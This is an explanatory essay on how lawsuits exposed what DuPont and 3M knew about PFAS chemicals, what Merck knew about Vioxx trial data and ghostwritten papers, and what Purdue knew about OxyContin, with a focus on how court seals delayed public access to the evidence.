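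DuPont settled in December 2005. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA (2005) described as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The theoretical maximum penalty for the 1981 pregnancy result alone was about $184 million. The EPA explained in a memo why it accepted so much less. A judge might have decided that the missing result had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut the maximum to about $6 million. A five-year time limit might have cut it to about $17 million. The agency had also weakened its case on the drinking water by running a partial amnesty for late reports in the 1990s, on terms so muddled that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of them.

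DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. The company admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from C8 at $1 billion a year. Economists have since asked whether concealment was profitable.

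### The settlement that paid for a study

In 2001 residents who had been drinking the water sued DuPont in West Virginia state court in a class action, *Leach v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours*. Bilott's documents could show that DuPont had worried about C8, but not whether C8 had made the residents ill. Without published research on people, each side would have had to hire experts to argue over evidence from rats and a few dozen workers.

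The parties settled in 2004, for as much as $342 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, without resolving whether C8 had made people ill. They jointly chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to study the community at DuPont's expense. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that C8 had more likely than not increased the disease among class members. *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension "Probably Linked" to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that one such finding obliged DuPont to pay up to $235 million for medical check-ups, including for people not yet ill. The company also had to install water filters. Once the panel had linked a disease to C8, DuPont could no longer deny in class members' trials that C8 can cause it, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by HPCBD,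 a law firm that represented the class.

About 69,000 people filled in questionnaires and gave blood in 2005 and 2006. Some 4,000 of them had worked at the plant. The researchers also estimated how much C8 people had taken in since the early 1950s, because one blood sample could not reveal what someone had been drinking thirty years earlier. By the end of 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions, which Betts (2014), in *PFOA and High Cholesterol*, lists:

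- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease
- high blood pressure in pregnancy
- high cholesterol

The list only partly matches what DuPont's scientists had worried about. They had found testicular tumors in rats in 1990, and the panel linked C8 to testicular cancer in people. But the panel found no probable link with liver disease, which had troubled DuPont's toxicologists since 1961, or with any cancer other than the two on the list. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Birth Defects* (2011) also found no probable link with birth defects, the concern that had led DuPont to move women out of their jobs. The internal studies were good reasons to investigate further and to tell the EPA, but someone relying on them alone would have made several wrong predictions.

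"More likely than not" is also a lower standard than scientists normally use to call something a cause. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, a more recent review, argues that later research casts doubt on the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease. Still, the settlement produced evidence that discovery could not have, because DuPont had never done a study like this. More than 3,500 people with linked diseases later settled their own claims for $670.7 million.

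### What Minnesota got out of 3M

In December 2010 the State of Minnesota sued 3M for polluting the groundwater east of Saint Paul with PFAS waste. Lori Swanson, the attorney general at the time, later told Congress that the case involved 27 million pages of documents and about 200 depositions (Swanson, 2019, *Testimony of Lori Swanson*). As the state's chief lawyer, she gave its side of the story, but she attached some of the documents, so readers can compare them with her account.

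One is a memo about a phone call in August 1975. Two university scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, had found a fluorine compound in blood from donors in Texas and New York, and Guy asked whether it might come from Scotchgard. The 3M employee who took the call wrote, "We plead ignorance", though he told Guy that Scotchgard was a different kind of material. That November, 3M's own laboratory found that the compound's chemical signature matched PFOS. Guy and Taves continued to believe it was probably PFOA.

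Swanson told Congress that 3M had misled the two scientists. The documents support her on the main point, but they are less damning than she made them sound. The same memo recommended keeping "scientists talking to scientists", and 3M's researchers visited the pair, analyzed a sample for them and reported back, but did not mention PFOS. An undated timeline in 3M's files records a company chemist's recollection that 3M's lawyers had urged the laboratory in 1979 not to reveal the compound's identity. This is a secondhand account of one man's memory. 3M later maintained that it had learned only in 1997 that its chemicals were widespread in human blood, which is hard to reconcile with the 1975 result.

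3M also tested its workers, and in 1976 it found that some at its Chemolite plant in Minnesota had up to a thousand times the normal amount of organic fluorine in their blood. Swanson did not mention that medical examinations, completed the following January, found no abnormalities that 3M's doctors attributed to the chemicals. 3M's medical director published a paper in 1980 on the high levels in workers, so the company kept quiet mainly about exposure among people who didn't work there.

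The papers on firefighting foam are harder to explain away. In 1988 a customer complained that it had relied on manufacturers' literature and called the foam biodegradable until a 3M chemist said it was not. That December Eric Reiner, a 3M employee, wrote to colleagues that it was not in the company's interest to "perpetuate the myth" that such chemicals were biodegradable. He added that his division had earlier refused to pay for the standard tests, partly because everyone was certain the chemicals would fail.

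Other documents concern 3M's handling of outside science. The Intercept (2018) reported that 3M planned in one internal document to "command the science" and that slides described the resulting studies partly as "defensive barriers to litigation". By 2008 one professor had received more than $2 million in 3M grants and was reviewing about half the papers in his field for journals. That year he advised the company by email to keep "bad" papers out of the literature because they would be hard to refute in court.

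3M had already produced some of these papers in an earlier lawsuit. The published copy of the 1975 phone memo carries a stamp from that case, *Palmer v. 3M*, in which the company produced it as confidential under a protective order. The memo became public because Minnesota used it. In November 2017 Swanson's office asked the judge for permission to seek punitive damages and supported the request with more than 130 exhibits. Shortly before the trial, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2018) filed a list of 777 exhibits.

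3M settled for $850 million on February 20, 2018, the day the trial was due to start, so no jury weighed any of this. The state put its trial exhibits on its website anyway. 3M said it had acted legally, and its chief technology officer told reporters, "we do not believe there is a PFC-related public health issue" (CBS News, *3M to pay $850 million to settle chemical disposal suit*). PFC is an older name for PFAS.

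### Where the cases stand in 2026

Thousands of later suits over firefighting foam, including claims by water suppliers and injured people, went to a single federal judge in South Carolina as an MDL. 3M settled with water suppliers in 2023 for $12.5 billion, according to FireRescue1's *3M settles firefighting foam lawsuits for over $7 billion* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey approved that state's separate settlements with 3M and DuPont, worth up to $2.5 billion over 25 years, according to Taft's *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B In New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026). Taft is Bilott's law firm, and he worked on the case for the state.

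On November 3, 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to people who blame PFAS for their illnesses. It admitted no wrongdoing. Between 115,000 and 120,000 plaintiffs are eligible, for an average of up to a little over $60,000 each. The deal covers kidney, testicular, liver and thyroid cancer, thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis. Four of these were on the C8 panel's list, and the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that current science supports no link with any other injury. Some local governments are still suing over their water, including Newport, North Carolina, whose claim the deal does not resolve (Public Radio East, *3M agrees to $7.35 billion settlement in nationwide PFAS firefighting foam litigation*, 2026).

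The November agreement is not a class action settlement, so no judge will hold a hearing on whether it is fair. It takes full effect only if enough plaintiffs sign up. Fox Rothschild's *3M $7.35 Billion PFAS Personal Injury Settlement* (2026) notes that the court has sealed the attachment detailing that condition.

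## Vioxx: trial data and ghostwritten papers

DuPont had tested C8 mainly on animals and studied only small groups of workers. Merck, the American company that made the painkiller Vioxx, had tested the drug on thousands of patients and had to send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA published data on heart attacks among these patients in 2001, years before most of the lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers also made public Merck's internal analyses, drafts and emails, which let outsiders compare what the company's staff had found with what it told the agency and doctors.

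Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) mainly for arthritis. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and swelling, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining and form blood clots. People who take these drugs for long periods can develop bleeding ulcers, and by one estimate such complications killed 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx blocked COX-2 but had little effect on COX-1. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, but Merck hoped it would be easier on the stomach.

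### VIGOR and APPROVe

In 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to find out. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centers in 22 countries. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day and the rest took naproxen, for a median of nine months. Serious stomach problems were about half as common on Vioxx, at 2.1 per 100 patients a year compared with 4.5. But 0.4 percent of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of naproxen patients.

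Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen. The idea was plausible, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether naproxen was protecting hearts or Vioxx was harming them. But naproxen would have had to prevent roughly three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Researchers who later pooled the studies of naproxen estimated that it reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent.

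Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, and the label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. APPROVe, the trial that ended sales, was designed to test whether Vioxx stopped colon growths from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, compared 25 milligrams a day with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Over three years, 3.6 percent of the Vioxx group had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 2.0 percent on placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the difference could not be attributed to naproxen protecting the heart, as it had been in VIGOR. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

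More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study, multiplies that number by the excess risk in APPROVe to estimate a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That estimate is probably far too high, since many of those people must have taken the drug for much less than three years.

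### Three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the figures with and without them:

| | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
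| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The overall risk did not change much. The bottom two rows matter more, because Bombardier and colleagues had reported no significant difference among patients who did not need aspirin for their hearts. A doctor could conclude from this that Vioxx was a worry only for people who already had heart disease. The editors called the contrast between the two groups misleading. With all three heart attacks included, the patients who did not need aspirin had a threefold risk, which is not reassuring even though the result just misses the usual test of significance.

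The editors had known about the missing heart attacks since the FDA published its data in 2001, but they had assumed the authors learned of them too late to include them. Then lawyers in the Vioxx litigation subpoenaed a memo dated July 5, 2000, which showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, with two rounds of revision still to come. A computer diskette also showed that someone had deleted other data about patients' hearts two days before the authors first submitted the paper. Curfman said a Merck editor had deleted the data, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

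Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after the cutoff date for the data and did not materially change the paper's conclusions. The editors stood by their criticism in 2006, noting that Merck had kept counting stomach problems for a month after it stopped counting heart attacks. The different cutoffs gave the drug's benefit a month longer to show up than its harm, even though setting a cutoff in advance normally guards against bias.

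### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. It did neither, but the trials compared 25 milligrams a day with a placebo in elderly people, so they were a good test of the drug's safety. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used court documents to compare how Merck's internal analysis, its report to the FDA and its published papers described the deaths in two of these trials. One, protocol 091, had 692 patients with Alzheimer's. The other, protocol 078, had 1,457 people with milder memory problems.

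In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted deaths by "intention to treat", which keeps patients in the group they were first assigned to even if they stop taking the drug. There were 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to placebo, a threefold risk with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77.

Three months later Merck gave the FDA different totals, 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. For the finished trial, it added deaths from the three months after the study ended, which changed the count from 13 against 3 to 14 against 8. For the trial still running, it left out patients who had died more than 14 days after their last dose, which changed the count from 21 against 9 to 15 against 9. Merck could defend this exclusion, because a death long after someone stops a drug is often unrelated to it. But if a drug does lasting damage, or makes people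 ill enough to quit, the exclusion leaves out some of the deaths it caused. Merck told the agency that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

The FDA noticed the excess deaths anyway, and in December 2001 it asked whether the committees that protected patients in the continuing trial knew about them. Merck answered that the differences were small and probably due to chance. It had not told the local ethics boards, and the trial had no independent safety committee. The trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003. The published papers, from 2004 and 2005, gave counts of deaths without statistical tests and described Vioxx as "generally well tolerated".

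Kronmal then analyzed the complete data files and found 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo. Heart disease accounted for most of the excess, with 21 deaths against 6. Deaths from causes other than cancer and heart disease were also twice as high on Vioxx, at 24 against 12. Heart damage from the drug is hard to connect to those deaths, so chance may have exaggerated the overall difference. But Merck's own statistician had found a threefold risk, and the people who agreed to stay in the trial in 2002 had no way of knowing that.

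### A trial run by the marketing department

Another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, compared Vioxx with naproxen for three months in about 5,500 people with osteoarthritis. The Annals of Internal Medicine published it in 2003. *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) analyzes Merck's correspondence, reports and presentations from two lawsuits. It concludes that Merck's marketing division designed the trial, handled its data and concealed its own role from the doctors, the patients and the ethics boards. A "seeding trial" is one that a company runs to get doctors used to prescribing its drug.

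Merck recruited about 600 doctors for the trial, with a target of only six patients each. *Bad Seed* (Poses, 2008), a blog post about the study, quotes an internal memo calling the doctors "a select group of critical customers". Six months after Vioxx went on sale, Merck checked these doctors' prescriptions and found that they prescribed the drug significantly more than a comparison group did. Doctors who volunteer to test a new drug may already favor it, so this does not prove that the trial persuaded them. But Merck would have had little reason to check if it had wanted only to learn about stomach upsets.

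Merck disputed its critics' account of ADVANTAGE's purpose. In an open letter to the journal, quoted in Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*, it called the study a double-blind, randomized trial that answered open questions about osteoarthritis patients in ordinary medical practices. VIGOR had indeed studied a different kind of arthritis. But Merck's head of research, Ed Scolnick, had called ADVANTAGE "intellectually redundant" in an internal memo, and a marketing employee had conceded that it might be a seeding study, adding, "let's not call it that in our internal documents."

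Sox and Rennie (2008) admitted in *Seeding Trials*, an Annals editorial, that the journal had published ADVANTAGE without knowing its purpose. They asked whether a trial is bad if it answers a worthwhile question but the company ran it to sell more of a drug. They suggested that doctors look less at a sponsor's motive and more at whether earlier trials have already answered the question.

### "External author?"

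The first author of the ADVANTAGE paper had no part in the trial until Merck gave him a manuscript that its employees had written, according to Poses. In *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008), Ross, Hill, Egilman and Krumholz looked for other cases in Merck's files, found about 250 relevant documents, and described two practices. For reports of clinical trials, Merck's employees often prepared the manuscript and then recruited university researchers, who were frequently listed as first or second author. One draft about an Alzheimer's trial listed "External author?" as the first author. For review articles, which summarize other people's research, marketing staff planned the article, hired a medical writing company to draft it, and offered an academic a fee to be its author, often the only one.

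Ross and colleagues also checked 96 published articles about Vioxx. Of the 24 reports of clinical trials, 22 disclosed that Merck had paid for the work. Of the 72 reviews, only 36 disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Merck acknowledged that it sometimes hired outside writers, but disputed that the named authors had contributed little. The documents cannot fully show how much they contributed, because Merck's files might have no record of an academic rewriting a draft on paper or arguing about it by phone. It is also unclear how many of the 36 reviews without a disclosure had ghostwriters, since some of their authors may have had nothing to disclose.

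### When was the danger detectable?

In *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* (2009), Ross and another group of colleagues combined 30 trials with 20,152 participants. They added the results in the order they had become available, each time comparing the rates of death or clot-related problems on Vioxx and on placebo. By December 2000 the rate was about twice as high on Vioxx as on placebo, though chance could still explain the difference. By June 2001 it was 35 percent higher, just at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and by September 2004 it was 43 percent higher. By this analysis, Merck could have detected the danger more than three years before it withdrew the drug.

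This is easier to see in hindsight, and repeatedly checking the data makes a false alarm more likely. The result also depends on which outcomes researchers count. In November 2001, Merck's researchers and outside colleagues published an analysis of 23 trials, including the two Alzheimer's trials, and found no excess of clots compared with placebo. They did not report deaths from all causes, although Merck's statistician had found the threefold risk seven months earlier.

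Outsiders also did not need a lawsuit to see that something was wrong. Within weeks of Vioxx's withdrawal, researchers who had pooled 18 trials from published papers and the FDA's files reported that data available by the end of 2000 already showed the drug more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. The FDA could have done the same calculation. But only Merck's internal documents could establish that its own staff had found an excess of deaths.

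### Paid by the plaintiffs

Most of the researchers who wrote these four studies had worked for people suing Merck. According to ABC7 New York, Hill said he and his colleagues came across the ADVANTAGE documents while working as paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation grant later paid for a wider search. Kronmal was a paid expert for plaintiffs from 2005 to 2007 and was still involved in Vioxx cases when his paper with Psaty came out. Psaty had taken no part in the litigation. Kronmal and Psaty said that nobody had paid them to write the paper and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had no role in it except to certify that the documents were public.

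Researchers without such a job could not have read most of these papers, because Merck, like other drug companies, produced many documents under confidentiality orders. Even Kronmal had to wait to publish until some of the documents became public at a 2005 trial in New Jersey, *Humeston v. Merck*, and he could not use the rest.

The payments matter less for the Alzheimer's trials than for the other studies, because Psaty and Kronmal put their documents online and the most damaging figures were Merck's own. Hill and Ross chose which of Merck's emails and memos to quote, so readers have to trust that the rest would not have changed their conclusions. Jonathan Edelman, a senior Merck scientist, complained that they had relied on "a limited selection of documents", according to MM+M. Their papers are good evidence that Merck used ghostwriters and ran a trial partly to sell Vioxx, but weaker evidence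 of how common these practices were. Merck maintained throughout that it had behaved properly. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter from the company to a medical journal, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion to the contrary "simply false".

### The settlement

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the roughly 27,000 lawsuits. It admitted no fault and had won most of the cases that reached a jury. Unlike the cigarette makers in Minnesota, Merck did not have to open its files to the public. Documents from *Humeston* had become public because lawyers used them at trial, and few trials remained after the settlement.

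Merck also never published the details of a third Alzheimer's trial, protocol 126, which had assigned 758 patients to Vioxx or a placebo. It stopped the trial early, in March 2001, after protocol 091 found no benefit. That November, Merck combined the deaths in all three trials in slides it circulated for an internal meeting. Patients assigned to Vioxx were about two and a half times as likely to have died as those assigned to a placebo.

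## OxyContin: what Purdue knew and how courts kept it sealed

Some of the worst Vioxx papers became public because lawyers used them at trial. Purdue Pharma, the Connecticut company that made the painkiller OxyContin, settled with West Virginia and Kentucky before trial, and judges in both states kept its documents under seal. A few of its internal papers did not become public for more than twenty years.

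### What Purdue told doctors

OxyContin went on sale in 1996. Each pill holds a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and releases it slowly. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that West Virginia later accused Purdue of telling doctors that one dose gave steady relief for twelve hours, and that this made the drug less addictive than other opioids. Both claims depended on the slow release. Someone who crushes the pill gets the whole dose at once, and a patient whose relief fades after eight hours may spend the next four in withdrawal, wanting another pill.

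Purdue has maintained that it did not know the risk of addiction until well after OxyContin reached the market (Armstrong and Joseph, 2018, *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules*). Its executives testified to Congress that for years they had been unaware of the drug's growing abuse, Democracy Now! reported. *Origins of an Epidemic*, a New York Times article by Meier (2018), revealed that federal prosecutors, in a confidential 2006 report, had found "significant" abuse in the first years after 1996 and thought Purdue had concealed it. Company officials had received reports that people were crushing and snorting the pills and stealing them from pharmacies, and sales representatives' notes from 1997 to 1999 mentioned the drug's street value.

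The prosecutors were trying to persuade their superiors to bring charges, and no court tested their conclusions. Reports of crushing and theft are also weak evidence of how often patients became addicted when they took the pills as directed. They are much stronger evidence against Purdue's claim that people were less likely to abuse OxyContin than other opioids.

In 2016, the Los Angeles Times reported from confidential company documents that in Purdue's own trials, conducted before OxyContin went on sale, many patients' relief had worn off before the twelve hours Purdue claimed. Purdue replied that the FDA had approved the twelve-hour schedule. That was true, but it did not address what doctors should do when a patient's pain came back early.

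Purdue also knew that doctors underestimated the drug's strength. In 1997 Michael Friedman, its head of marketing, wrote to Richard Sackler, whose family owned the company, that many doctors thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine. "I do not plan to do anything about that," he wrote. Sackler replied, "I agree with you." OxyContin is about twice as potent as morphine. The exchange is about strength rather than addiction, but a doctor who thinks a drug is mild will probably prescribe it to more people. The exchange became public only in 2019, when ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained a sealed court document that quoted it.

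### The first settlements and the guilty plea

West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue, in 2001. In discovery, the company handed over thousands of pages, including internal memos and notes from sales calls. It settled for $10 million in 2004, and Judge Booker T. Stephens granted its request to seal the evidence. Mountain State Spotlight's *For 20 years, Purdue Pharma has kept OxyContin records sealed* (2021) reports that another judge opened the file in 2016 after a request from STAT, a Boston news outlet that covers health and medicine.

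The file showed that the officials who ran West Virginia's health plan for state employees had spotted the warning signs early and wanted to limit OxyContin to terminally ill cancer patients. AJMC's *WVa Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic* describes how Purdue paid rebates to Merck Medco, which managed the plan's drug benefits, so that doctors would not need approval before prescribing the drug. Drug makers often pay rebates to avoid such restrictions, so the payments did not by themselves prove a cover-up. But officials in other states could have used the warning in 2004.

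Patients in Putnam County, West Virginia, also brought a class action in 2001. Early in the case, the two sides agreed to a protective order that let Purdue keep the records secret, and they settled in 2007 on undisclosed terms. HBO and The Washington Post were still trying to unseal that file in January 2021.

In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to a federal felony, misbranding OxyContin with the intent to defraud or mislead. According to *Purdue Pharma L.P. v. Boston Globe Life Sciences Media, LLC* (Acree, 2018), a Kentucky appeals court opinion, the company admitted that its marketing had falsely claimed that OxyContin carried a lower risk of addiction and abuse than other medicines, and that patients were less likely to develop tolerance or suffer withdrawal. It agreed to pay $600 million, and three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors.

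The prosecutors had set out their evidence in a 120-page memo and proposed felony charges against top executives, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to Stanford's Scope blog. WBUR (2018) reported that the effort stopped after Purdue's lawyers met political appointees at the Justice Department. The timing looks bad, but the officials may have backed down because they thought the case was weak. A criminal trial would have put the company's documents in open court. The public learned from the plea that Purdue had misled doctors, but not who at the company had known what, or when. The memo stayed confidential for twelve years.

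### Kentucky's 17 million pages

As part of the plea, Purdue set aside almost $60 million for states that agreed to settle their claims, and forty-nine did. Kentucky refused and sued in October 2007, together with Pike County, in rural Appalachia. The state alleged that Purdue had misled doctors, consumers and officials about addiction, leaving Kentucky to pay for the result through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and programs to deal with abuse of the drug.

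Purdue had the case moved to federal court, where it stayed for several years. When it returned to Pike County in late 2013, the two sides began discovery and drafted a 33-page protective order, which the judge approved. Either side could mark a document confidential without asking the judge. Anyone filing such a document had to do so under seal, and the attorney general could not release it under the state's open-records law. Purdue produced more than 17 million pages.

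Purdue then missed the deadline to admit or deny a list of factual statements from Kentucky, and under the state's rules the judge treated the statements as admitted. Purdue asked an appeals court to block his ruling, lost, and went to the Kentucky Supreme Court. On December 18, 2015, before that court had ruled, Purdue settled for $24 million. OxyContin sales had been approaching $2 billion a year in 2004, according to Armstrong, so the settlement equaled four or five days of sales at that rate.

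The settlement kept the protective order in force. The attorney general also agreed to destroy the state's copies of the documents or return them to Purdue, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*. But Kentucky requires parties to file most discovery papers with the court, so a small part of the 17 million pages remained in a sealed file at the Pike County courthouse. Had the case been in federal court, where most discovery papers are never filed, little might have been left to unseal.

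The file included the testimony of Richard Sackler, a founder's son who had been Purdue's president and co-chairman of its board. Kentucky's lawyers had questioned him on August 28, 2015, and the transcript was 337 pages long. ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition* describes the deposition as probably the only time, up to then, that a member of the family had answered questions under oath about the illegal marketing of OxyContin.

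STAT first asked the attorney general for the transcript, but he refused, citing the protective order and the settlement. In March 2016 STAT asked the Pike County judge, Steven Combs, to unseal it and the other papers in the file. He agreed in May, writing that he saw "no higher value" than letting the public see the facts for itself. Purdue appealed, and Combs put his order on hold.

Purdue argued that the public's right to court documents exists so that people can check on judges, and that these documents had hardly figured in any judge's decision. Combs had ruled on only one of the five sealed discovery disputes and had never decided whether Purdue was liable. The company also said it would not have settled without the seal. Both arguments were serious, and the first might well have succeeded in a federal court.

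The appeals court rejected Purdue's arguments on December 14, 2018. Judge Glenn Acree wrote that Kentucky law presumes that the public may see anything in a court's file, including discovery papers, unless someone gives a good enough reason to close it. He added that the state's claim against Purdue belonged to the people of Kentucky. Without the records, they could not tell whether the attorney general had settled it for too little.

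The Kentucky Supreme Court declined to review the decision on August 21, 2019, according to Mealey's (2019). Five days later, officials were shipping the file back to Pike County. WUKY's *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public* (2019) put the file at 17 million pages, but Acree had written that the parties filed relatively few of the pages Purdue produced. ProPublica had published the transcript from a leaked copy in February 2019, but the video of Sackler's testimony and hundreds of other documents had remained sealed.

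### The Massachusetts complaint

Similar material became public much faster in Massachusetts. The state sued Purdue in 2018 and named eight members of the Sackler family as defendants, along with other directors and executives. Its amended complaint quoted internal documents, and the court at first kept the complaint from the public. On January 18, 2019, news organizations including the publishers of The Wall Street Journal and The Boston Globe asked the judge to release it. An unredacted version was public within weeks.

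Most of the documents quoted in the Massachusetts complaint came from a federal multidistrict litigation in Cleveland, where hundreds of cities, counties, states and tribes were suing opioid makers and distributors. Purdue had produced more than 45 million pages there in confidence, and many of them might never have become public if the case had settled. Once Massachusetts had quoted some of them, a judge had to decide whether the public could read the complaint, which was part of the court's own file.

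The complaint dealt mainly with what Purdue did after its guilty plea in 2007, while Kentucky's papers covered the earlier years. According to Armstrong, a newly public passage described how Purdue had explored selling treatment for opioid addiction, which it called an "attractive market". The passage suggests that people in the company thought there were many addicted patients to treat, though Purdue could say that treating addiction is worthwhile whoever does it. A complaint is one side's selection of quotations, and readers could not yet check the documents behind it.

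### How much the secrecy cost

Kentucky's settlement kept the court file closed for about three years and eight months, from December 2015 to August 2019. For most of that time, Purdue was appealing Combs's order to open it. Sackler's testimony became public sooner, after about three and a half years, because of the leak.

Purdue kept selling OxyContin while the file was closed, and promoted it to doctors for about the first two years, until it announced in 2018 that it would stop marketing opioids. By a rough estimate, its OxyContin sales over the whole period were $4 billion to $7 billion. The upper figure assumes that the drug still sold at close to its 2004 rate, and the lower one assumes sales of $1 billion a year, about what the company paid its owners on average. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) reports that members of the family that owned Purdue received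 about $10.7 billion from 2008 through 2018. Most of the sales would probably have happened even if the file had been open, since many patients had good reasons to take the drug and doctors had known about the guilty plea since 2007.

The West Virginia seal probably did more damage. It lasted twelve years, and for the first three Purdue had not admitted misleading anyone. Reuters counts judges among those who deepened and prolonged the epidemic. Boing Boing (2019), summarizing the Reuters investigation, notes that 245,000 Americans had died of opioid overdoses by the time the evidence came out.

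That number includes deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl. Some of those people had started on prescription pills, but nobody can tell from the total how many people would have lived if the documents had been public. Publication would have saved lives only if doctors or regulators had read the documents and restricted the drug, and if fewer patients had then become addicted without too many others turning to heroin. Publicity did not reform Purdue, which pleaded guilty in 2020 to more federal crimes, committed in the decade after its first plea. It admitted telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective program to keep its pills off the black market when it did not. It had also paid doctors, through a speakers program, to prescribe its drugs.

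Even without an estimate of deaths, we can conclude that Purdue heard about abuse soon after it launched OxyContin, told doctors that the drug was less open to abuse than others, and decided in 1997 not to correct a mistake about its strength. Doctors and state officials had to make decisions about OxyContin without knowing this, even though courthouses held the evidence for part of that time.

### The Sacklers' account and the bankruptcy

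Richard Sackler denied that his family was to blame, and ProPublica published video of his answers in *Watch Richard Sackler Deny His Family's Role in the Opioid Crisis*. Purdue argued that it had only a small share of the prescription painkiller market. ProPublica replied that the company's data understated its role, and counting prescriptions without adjusting for strength does make the maker of a strong pill look small. The family said that nearly half of the $10.7 billion went to taxes paid on behalf of the business.

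Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing more than 2,600 lawsuits, and the secrecy continued in bankruptcy court. Creditors investigating whether the company had hidden assets asked the court for hundreds of thousands of pages that Purdue and the Sacklers had withheld, but their motions were heavily redacted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Under a plan approved in 2021, the Sacklers would have paid $4.3 billion over nine years and received lifetime protection from lawsuits, even from states that had not agreed to it. *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026) recounts that eight states and the District of Columbia appealed, and a federal judge threw the plan out that December. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a deal that shielded the family (Associated Press, *The Supreme Court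 just rejected a deal with the maker of OxyContin*, 2024). The bankruptcy court approved a new plan in November 2025. Under it, only people and governments that accept the payments give up the right to sue the Sacklers over opioids. *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* (Wolf, 2025) quotes an assurance given at the hearing that "no party is buying immunity".

On April 28, 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo listened to victims and their families for about five hours, then sentenced Purdue for the crimes it had admitted in 2020. The penalties totaled $8.3 billion, but the government had agreed to collect only $225 million so that more money could go to the settlement. Prosecutors had charged no individuals. Steve Miller, who had become chairman to guide Purdue through the bankruptcy, apologized "for everything they did".

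The plan took effect on May 1, 2026. Purdue shut down, and its business passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company that is barred from advertising its opioids. The settlement is worth $7.4 billion, mostly from the Sacklers, who paid $1.5 billion at the start and will pay the rest over 15 years. It requires Purdue and the family to publish more than 30 million documents.

Individual victims who can prove that they or their relatives took Purdue's drugs can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, told the court that she expected nothing because she could not find his 23-year-old medical records. By May, about 40 percent of individual claims had failed (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

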